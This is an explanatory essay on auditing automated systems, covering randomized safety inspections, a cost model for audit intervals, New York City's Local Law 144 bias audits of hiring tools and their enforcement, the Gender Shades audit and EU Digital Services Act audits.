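Random selection matters because inspectors usually go where something has just gone wrong. After an unusually bad year, injuries at such a workplace might fall even without an inspection, so the drop could be wrongly attributed to the inspection. Levine, Toffel and Johnson (2012), in *Randomized government safety inspections reduce worker injuries with no detectable job loss*, avoided this problem by comparing 409 randomly inspected workplaces with 409 similar eligible ones that the regulator had not picked.

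In testimony to Congress, Levine (2012) reported that the inspected firms had 9 per cent fewer injuries and 26 per cent lower workers' compensation costs than the uninspected firms. The researchers found no negative effect on sales, credit ratings, employment or wages. This is good evidence that an outside inspection can prevent harm without doing serious damage to the inspected firms.

The study may even understate the benefit. Every eligible workplace knew an inspector might come, so some uninspected ones may have become safer too, and the comparison can't detect that.

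It is less clear how much of this would apply to AI. A safety inspector looks for hazards that people already understand, such as a machine without a guard, and works for a government that can impose fines. An auditor of a language model often has neither advantage. The study also compared inspection with no inspection, so it supports auditing but is little help in choosing between yearly and quarterly audits.

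Regulators can at least concentrate inspections where they are likely to do most good. Arnold Ventures' *A Randomized Controlled Trial of Workplace Health and Safety Inspections* describes a later trial by the same researchers of a federal programme that sends inspectors to the most hazardous workplaces outside construction, particularly those with injury rates two to four times the national average. An AI regulator could similarly audit a lender more often if there were an unusual number of complaints about it.

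### When more audits cost too much

Suppose an audit of the bank's loan program costs $50,000, including staff time. A new fault arises every two years on average and costs customers $20,000 a month until an auditor finds it. Each audit has a 50 per cent chance of finding it, and the bank then fixes it immediately. These are invented figures, but with them the timing formula gives the following monthly averages:

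| Time between audits | Cost of audits | Harm from undiscovered faults | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 months | $2,083 | $30,000 | $32,083 |
| 12 months | $4,167 | $15,000 | $19,167 |
| 6 months | $8,333 | $7,500 | $15,833 |
| 3 months | $16,667 | $3,750 | $20,417 |

Two audits a year are the best of these options. In general, the cheapest interval is:

best *T* = √[ cost of an audit ÷ ( faults per month × monthly harm per fault × (1/*d* − 1/2) ) ]

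For the bank, the best interval is 6.3 months. The same fault at a small lender with a hundredth of the customers would do only about $200 of harm a month. If the small lender's audit also cost $50,000, its best interval would be ten times as long, a little over five years. If a simpler audit cost $5,000, the best interval would be about 20 months. A law that required quarterly audits of both lenders would make the small one spend $200,000 a year, at $50,000 each, to prevent very little harm, and might drive it out of business.

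SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act deal with this by exempting smaller developers. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act*, from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, describes the federal bill as focusing oversight on the largest developers and the most advanced models. A $1 million audit would cost any company that Illinois covers at most 0.2 per cent of its yearly revenue. But revenue is a poor measure of danger. A start-up with a powerful model and hardly any customers would escape audits under both, even if it had spent $5 billion on development.

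Small deployers can also share the cost of an audit. If 200 lenders use the same scoring program, one $200,000 audit of the developer's model costs each of them $1,000. Each lender would still need a short check of its own data and pass mark, because the developer's auditor never sees them.

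## What happens after an audit

The audit interval calculations assumed that the bank repairs every fault as soon as the auditor finds it. A real bank may need some pressure to do so, and that pressure can come from several sources.

| Source of pressure | How a finding could lead to a change | What could prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A duty to fix | The bank may not use the program until it passes | The law sets no standard, or nobody checks the repair |
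| Publicity | Bad results embarrass the bank or drive customers away | The bank hides the report, or nobody reads it |
| Regulators | Officials investigate and impose a fine | They lack staff, expertise or complaints to follow up |
| Buyers and insurers | Lenders stop buying the program, or insurers charge more to cover it | They see only a summary, or the harm costs them nothing |
| Courts | A refused applicant sues, with the finding as evidence | She never hears of the finding or can't afford a lawyer |

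New York City's Local Law 144, the first law to require independent bias audits of commercial hiring software, relies mainly on publicity.

### What New York requires

Since July 2023, an employer may not use an automated tool to help decide whom to hire or promote in New York City unless an independent auditor has examined it for bias within the past year. The employer must also post a summary of the results on its website and tell candidates about the tool. Under the city's rules, reproduced in AGORA's *NYC Rules Amendment for Automated Employment Decisionmaking Tools*, the auditor can't have helped develop the tool or have a financial interest in the employer or the tool's vendor, though the employer still hires the auditor.

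The auditor must calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

impact ratio = selection rate of the group ÷ selection rate of the most selected group

If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 24 of 100 women, the selection rates are 0.40 and 0.24, so the impact ratio for women is 0.24 ÷ 0.40 = 0.6. If a tool scores candidates instead of selecting them, the auditor replaces the selection rate with the share of each group that scores above the median for all candidates.

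US agencies generally regard a ratio below 0.8 as evidence that a hiring method puts a group at a disadvantage. This "four-fifths rule" is a rule of thumb, not the legal test for discrimination. Local Law 144 sets no minimum, so an employer whose tool has a ratio of 0.6 can publish that figure and keep using the tool, though other discrimination laws still apply. The Department of Consumer and Worker Protection (DCWP), which enforces the law, tells employers that the law "does not require any specific actions based on the results".

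The idea was that applicants would avoid employers with bad audit results, employers would then want fairer tools, and vendors would supply them. Groves, Metcalf and colleagues (2024) interviewed 17 auditors and other specialists for *Auditing Work* and concluded that this reasoning was faulty. One problem is that applicants have little choice. They can ask for a human to assess them instead, but the employer only has to agree if another law requires it, for example because the applicant has a disability. If the employer refuses, applicants can avoid the tool only by not applying.

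### Employers decide whether the law covers them

The law applies only if a tool replaces or "substantially" assists human judgement. Under the city's rules, this means the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives it more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule a conclusion reached in another way. An employer that gives the tool's score 60 per cent of the weight and an interview 40 per cent therefore needs an audit, but an employer that uses the same software with those weights reversed does not.

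Each employer makes this judgement for itself, and applicants have no formal way to challenge it. According to Groves and colleagues, industry lobbying narrowed the definition so much that most companies considered their tools exempt.

In late 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students search for the required documents as if they were looking for jobs, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer (*Null Compliance*, 2024). The students found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to candidates across 391 employers. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in New York, 14 had posted an audit.

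These figures don't show how many employers broke the law. An employer without a report might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool is exempt, might be waiting for an auditor, or might never have heard of the law. Wright and colleagues call this uncertainty "null compliance". When they and *Consumer Reports* wrote to employers, 26 replied, and 23 said the law didn't apply to them.

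Several auditors said they had clients who paid for an audit and then did not publish it. This can be rational, because anyone who wants to sue can use a low ratio as evidence. The fine for not publishing is at most $1,500 a day per violation, or $547,500 a year, and a discrimination case can cost much more.

If employers with bad results do not publish them, the published results will look too good. Only nine of the 386 impact ratios that Wright and colleagues collected were below 0.8, yet auditors interviewed by Groves and colleagues thought many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, fell below that level. Suppose 100 employers commission audits and half get a bad result. If 20 of the employers with good results publish them and only one employer with a bad result does, 95 per cent of the published audits will be favourable.

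### What the published figures can hide

For *Auditing the Audits* (2025), Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues collected all the audits they could find up to November 2024, a total of 116 from 44 reports. Of these, 53 per cent contained at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This is a worse result than the earlier count, partly because each audit contains many ratios and only one has to be low for the audit to be included in the 53 per cent. All the low ratios involved race, alone or combined with sex.

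The true figures could be worse, because 83 per cent of the audits lacked the race or sex of some applicants. If a tool selects 40 of 100 men and 36 of 100 women, the ratio of women's selection rate to men's is 0.9. Suppose another 50 applicants, all women, didn't state their sex. If the tool rejected all 50, the selection rate for women would be 36 ÷ 150 = 0.24 and the ratio would be 0.6. If it selected all 50, the ratio would be 1.43.

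Gerchick and colleagues did this calculation for the published audits that gave enough information. Under the extreme assumption that all the missing applicants belonged to the group in question, 70 per cent of the ratios could have been below 0.8. The figure falls to 28 per cent under the more realistic assumption that the missing applicants had the same mix of groups as the others.

Other audits had even less connection with real applicants. The law allows test data when an employer has too little data of its own, and 16 per cent of the reports used it. One audit invented applicants and gave them scores from a random number generator, so it couldn't reveal anything about how the tool scores people. Groves and colleagues heard about a client that had no record of applicants' sex and assumed that half were women.

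An employer may also rely on data pooled from several companies that use the same tool. Readers often can't tell how much of that data, if any, came from the employer whose website they are on. Cen and Alur add that the rules don't specify whether the audit should cover the tool alone or the whole hiring process.

The median causes a different problem for tools that give scores, because the published impact ratio can be correct without showing applicants a disparity at the cut-off that decides who gets an interview. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0, which indicates parity. But if the employer interviews only people who score above 80, and 20 men and five women do, the impact ratio for interviews is 0.25.

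Filippi, Zannone and colleagues (2023), in *Local Law 144*, found this in real hiring data. A recruitment company had scored 77,460 candidates with ten models and passed those who got at least 50 out of 100. The researchers checked each model for differences by sex and by ethnicity, making 20 comparisons. In three of them, the ratio for some group fell below 0.8 with the company's cut-off but not with the median as the cut-off.

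Filippi and colleagues suggest calculating the ratio at every possible cut-off, then reporting either the average or the share of cut-offs where the ratio is at least 0.8. An employer with a fixed cut-off could just report the ratio at that point. They work for Holistic AI, which sells these audits, but their objection is arithmetic that anyone can check.

A few of the auditors whom Groves and colleagues interviewed credited the law with leading clients to document their AI systems and give more of their staff a say in how the company uses them. None of the studies could establish whether discrimination fell.

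### How the city enforced the law

DCWP waited for complaints and got few. In June 2025, its commissioner at the time told the City Council that the agency was not an expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for the law (Mayuga, 2025, *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga*). She described its approach as "education-first".

The New York State Comptroller, whose office audits public bodies, published a review of this work in December 2025, which DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) summarises. When the Comptroller's staff phoned the city's 311 helpline with test complaints about hiring tools, 75 per cent of the calls never reached DCWP. The small number of complaints was therefore poor evidence that employers were obeying the law.

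DCWP also checked the audits that 32 companies had posted and found one violation. The Comptroller's staff checked the same audits and found at least 17 possible violations. No court has ruled on those 17, and some may turn out to be harmless, but a gap this large suggests that DCWP's check was superficial. DCWP had not used its own enforcement workbook or consulted the city's technology office. Repeat measurements exposed bad pollution audits in Gujarat in a similar way.

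DCWP accepted most of the Comptroller's recommendations. It promised to route complaints properly, train its staff and, where appropriate, interview employers and have them demonstrate their tools. The agency has a new commissioner, Sam Levine, who previously ran consumer protection at the Federal Trade Commission. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This in New York City* (2026) reports that the mayor has given DCWP more money and staff, and that algorithmic decision-making was an early focus for Levine. The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections* reported in October 2026 that Levine has emphasised enforcing existing laws.

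These changes should help the city catch employers that fail to publish a required audit. But Local Law 144 still gives the city no way to stop an employer from using a tool with a ratio of 0.6. The Council's *A Local Law to conduct a study and publish a report* (2026) only requires research into how such tools affect the city's own employees.

Amendments to the Illinois Human Rights Act, in force since 1 January 2026, prohibit the discriminatory use of AI in employment decisions (Washington Legal Foundation, 2026). A bad audit result there could lead to a legal case against the employer.

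### Courts, buyers and insurers

New York's figures could also have consequences under federal law. Under the disparate impact provisions of the Civil Rights Act, an employer may have to justify a hiring test that disproportionately excludes one group, even if nobody meant to discriminate. Burrows (2026), in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age*, calls civil rights law one of the few existing ways to hold users of automated hiring systems accountable. Burrows used to chair the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces it. But the Trump administration is attacking the disparate impact provisions, so an employer that publishes a low ratio may now face less risk of federal enforcement, though applicants can still sue.

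The two best-known cases did not depend on New York's audits. The EEOC settled with iTutorGroup, a tutoring company, in 2023 over software that automatically rejected older applicants. In May 2025 a federal court in California gave preliminary approval for a collective action against Workday, according to *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring* (2026). Both cases began before New York started to enforce its law. Workday is a vendor of hiring software, whereas Local Law 144 puts duties only on employers and employment agencies.

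Some vendors commission their own audits, presumably to attract customers. Others, according to Groves and colleagues, have been reluctant to give auditors the data they need, and an employer with no alternative supplier can't put much pressure on them. Employers can also choose not to use such tools. One told Wright and colleagues that it had avoided them for its New York jobs because of the law, although it used them elsewhere.

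An insurer could charge more after a bad audit. Suppose an employer's chance of losing a $1 million discrimination case is 1 per cent a year with a fair tool and 5 per cent with a biased one. The expected cost rises from $10,000 to $50,000 a year, so an insurer that saw the audit might charge $40,000 a year more until the employer fixed the tool. This works only if victims can discover the bias and sue, because an insurer has no reason to charge for harm that never leads to a claim.

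### An audit that embarrassed companies

Publicity worked much better for face-analysis software. *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018) tested how well commercial products from IBM, Microsoft and the Chinese company Megvii (Face++) could tell men from women in 1,270 photographs of members of parliament from three African and three European countries. The products misclassified at most 0.8 per cent of lighter-skinned men, but between 20.8 and 34.7 per cent of darker-skinned women.

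The researchers named the companies. In August 2018, Raji and Buolamwini retested the three products for *Actionable Auditing* (2019) and also tested products from Amazon and Kairos, which the first audit had not covered.

| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, 2017 | Error rate, 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
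| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies had released new versions within seven months of the first audit. Amazon and Kairos, which were not named, had error rates in 2018 much like those of the named companies a year earlier. This is good evidence that naming companies made a difference, but not proof. Nobody had tested Amazon and Kairos in 2017, so they may have been improving too, from a worse starting point. The named companies also knew which photographs the researchers had used, so some of their improvement may not have carried over to other faces.

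This audit was unusually effective because the researchers needed no permission, since anyone could buy access to the products, and could repeat the test to see whether the companies had fixed the problem. The result was also easy to understand and compare. New York's audits have almost none of these advantages. Employers control the data and choose whether to publish, and readers can't rerun the test.

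Publicity also pushes companies to fix whatever the audit measured. Better accuracy did not settle whether the police should use face analysis at all, and it might even make a product more attractive for surveillance.

### A duty to answer the auditor

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to pay for an independent audit every year. The audit covers their duties under the Act, such as explaining why they removed a post and reducing "systemic risks", which include the spread of illegal content and harm to elections.

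A platform must respond to a bad result, whereas an employer in New York can publish one and carry on. If the auditor's opinion isn't fully positive, the platform has a month to adopt a report on how it will carry out the auditor's recommendations. If it rejects one, it must give its reasons and describe what it will do instead. It later publishes both the audit report and its own. The European Commission can fine a platform up to 6 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover for breaking the Act.

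The first audits appeared in late 2024. Auditors gave several platforms, including X, a negative overall opinion. A negative conclusion about a single duty makes the overall opinion negative, so a platform that meets 79 of 80 duties gets the same overall opinion as one that meets ten. Readers have to look at the separate conclusions to see how far a platform complied.

The best-known early changes came from the Commission's own investigations. In August 2024, for example, TikTok made a binding commitment to withdraw an EU scheme that rewarded people for watching videos. The Commission had opened that case in April, before the first audits came out. A platform's written response to its auditor helps a regulator by putting a promise on record, but a promise to improve a process may do little for users.

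*Taming the Few* (Laux, Wachter and Mittelstadt, 2021) warned, before the Act became law, that platforms might capture auditors whom they choose and pay. Vague criteria increase that risk. The Act requires "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against systemic risks without defining how much reduction is enough, so an auditor may judge a platform largely by the platform's own benchmarks. Some auditors also declined to reach conclusions on matters that the Commission was already investigating, which left gaps on the most disputed subjects.

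Even so, a duty to respond would fill a gap in New York's law. An employer with a ratio of 0.6 would have to fix the tool, stop using it, or publicly justify it. A strict ban on any ratio below 0.8 would be easier to enforce, but it would catch some tools by chance when there were few applicants, and it would give employers another reason to classify their tools as exempt.

### When a pass misleads

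False assurance occurs when an audit gives people more confidence than its evidence supports. It can occur even if the auditor is honest and every figure is correct, because readers mistake a narrow finding for a general one.

A tool like the software in the iTutorGroup case could get a perfect result in a Local Law 144 audit while rejecting every older applicant, because these audits cover sex, race and ethnicity, but not age or disability. Suppose 1,000 men and 1,000 women apply for a job, and 200 of each are over 55. A tool rejects everyone over 55 and selects half of the rest. It selects 400 men and 400 women, so the impact ratio for sex is 1.0.

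Auditors are also allowed to leave out any group that makes up less than 2 per cent of the data. Wright and colleagues found that employers had omitted a fifth of the ratios for this reason, mostly those for Indigenous groups. The exception is statistically sound, because a ratio based on six people means very little, but members of those groups could easily assume that a clean report covers them.

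Companies and journalists encourage people to read these audits as proof that software is unbiased. Gerchick and colleagues found a vendor that said its audit had ensured that its screening features were "not influenced by any biases". One auditor declared that tools had "passed" even when most of the applicants' demographic data was missing, and the researchers found no published audit in which that auditor had failed anyone. When the law took effect, some news reports said it made companies prove that their software wasn't racist or sexist, although it has never required this.

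False assurance does harm if people become less careful. Suppose a hiring tool wrongly rejects 1,000 good candidates a year, and recruiters who distrust it recheck 30 per cent of its rejections. This corrects 300 mistakes and leaves 700. After the tool passes an audit, the recruiters recheck only 10 per cent. Unless the audit leads to repairs, 900 good candidates are now wrongly rejected. The repairs would have to prevent about 220 of the original 1,000 mistakes to bring the number back to 700.

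An audit summary would be clearer if it began by stating that the auditor compared selection rates by sex and race, did not examine age or disability, and lacked data on a specified share of applicants. Regulators could also forbid companies from advertising a "pass" without naming the criterion. Gerchick and colleagues recommend testing for bias against more groups and keeping all audits, including old ones, in a public repository. Some employers had replaced the previous year's audit with a new one at the same web address, so readers who saw a good result could not tell whether it followed a bad one.
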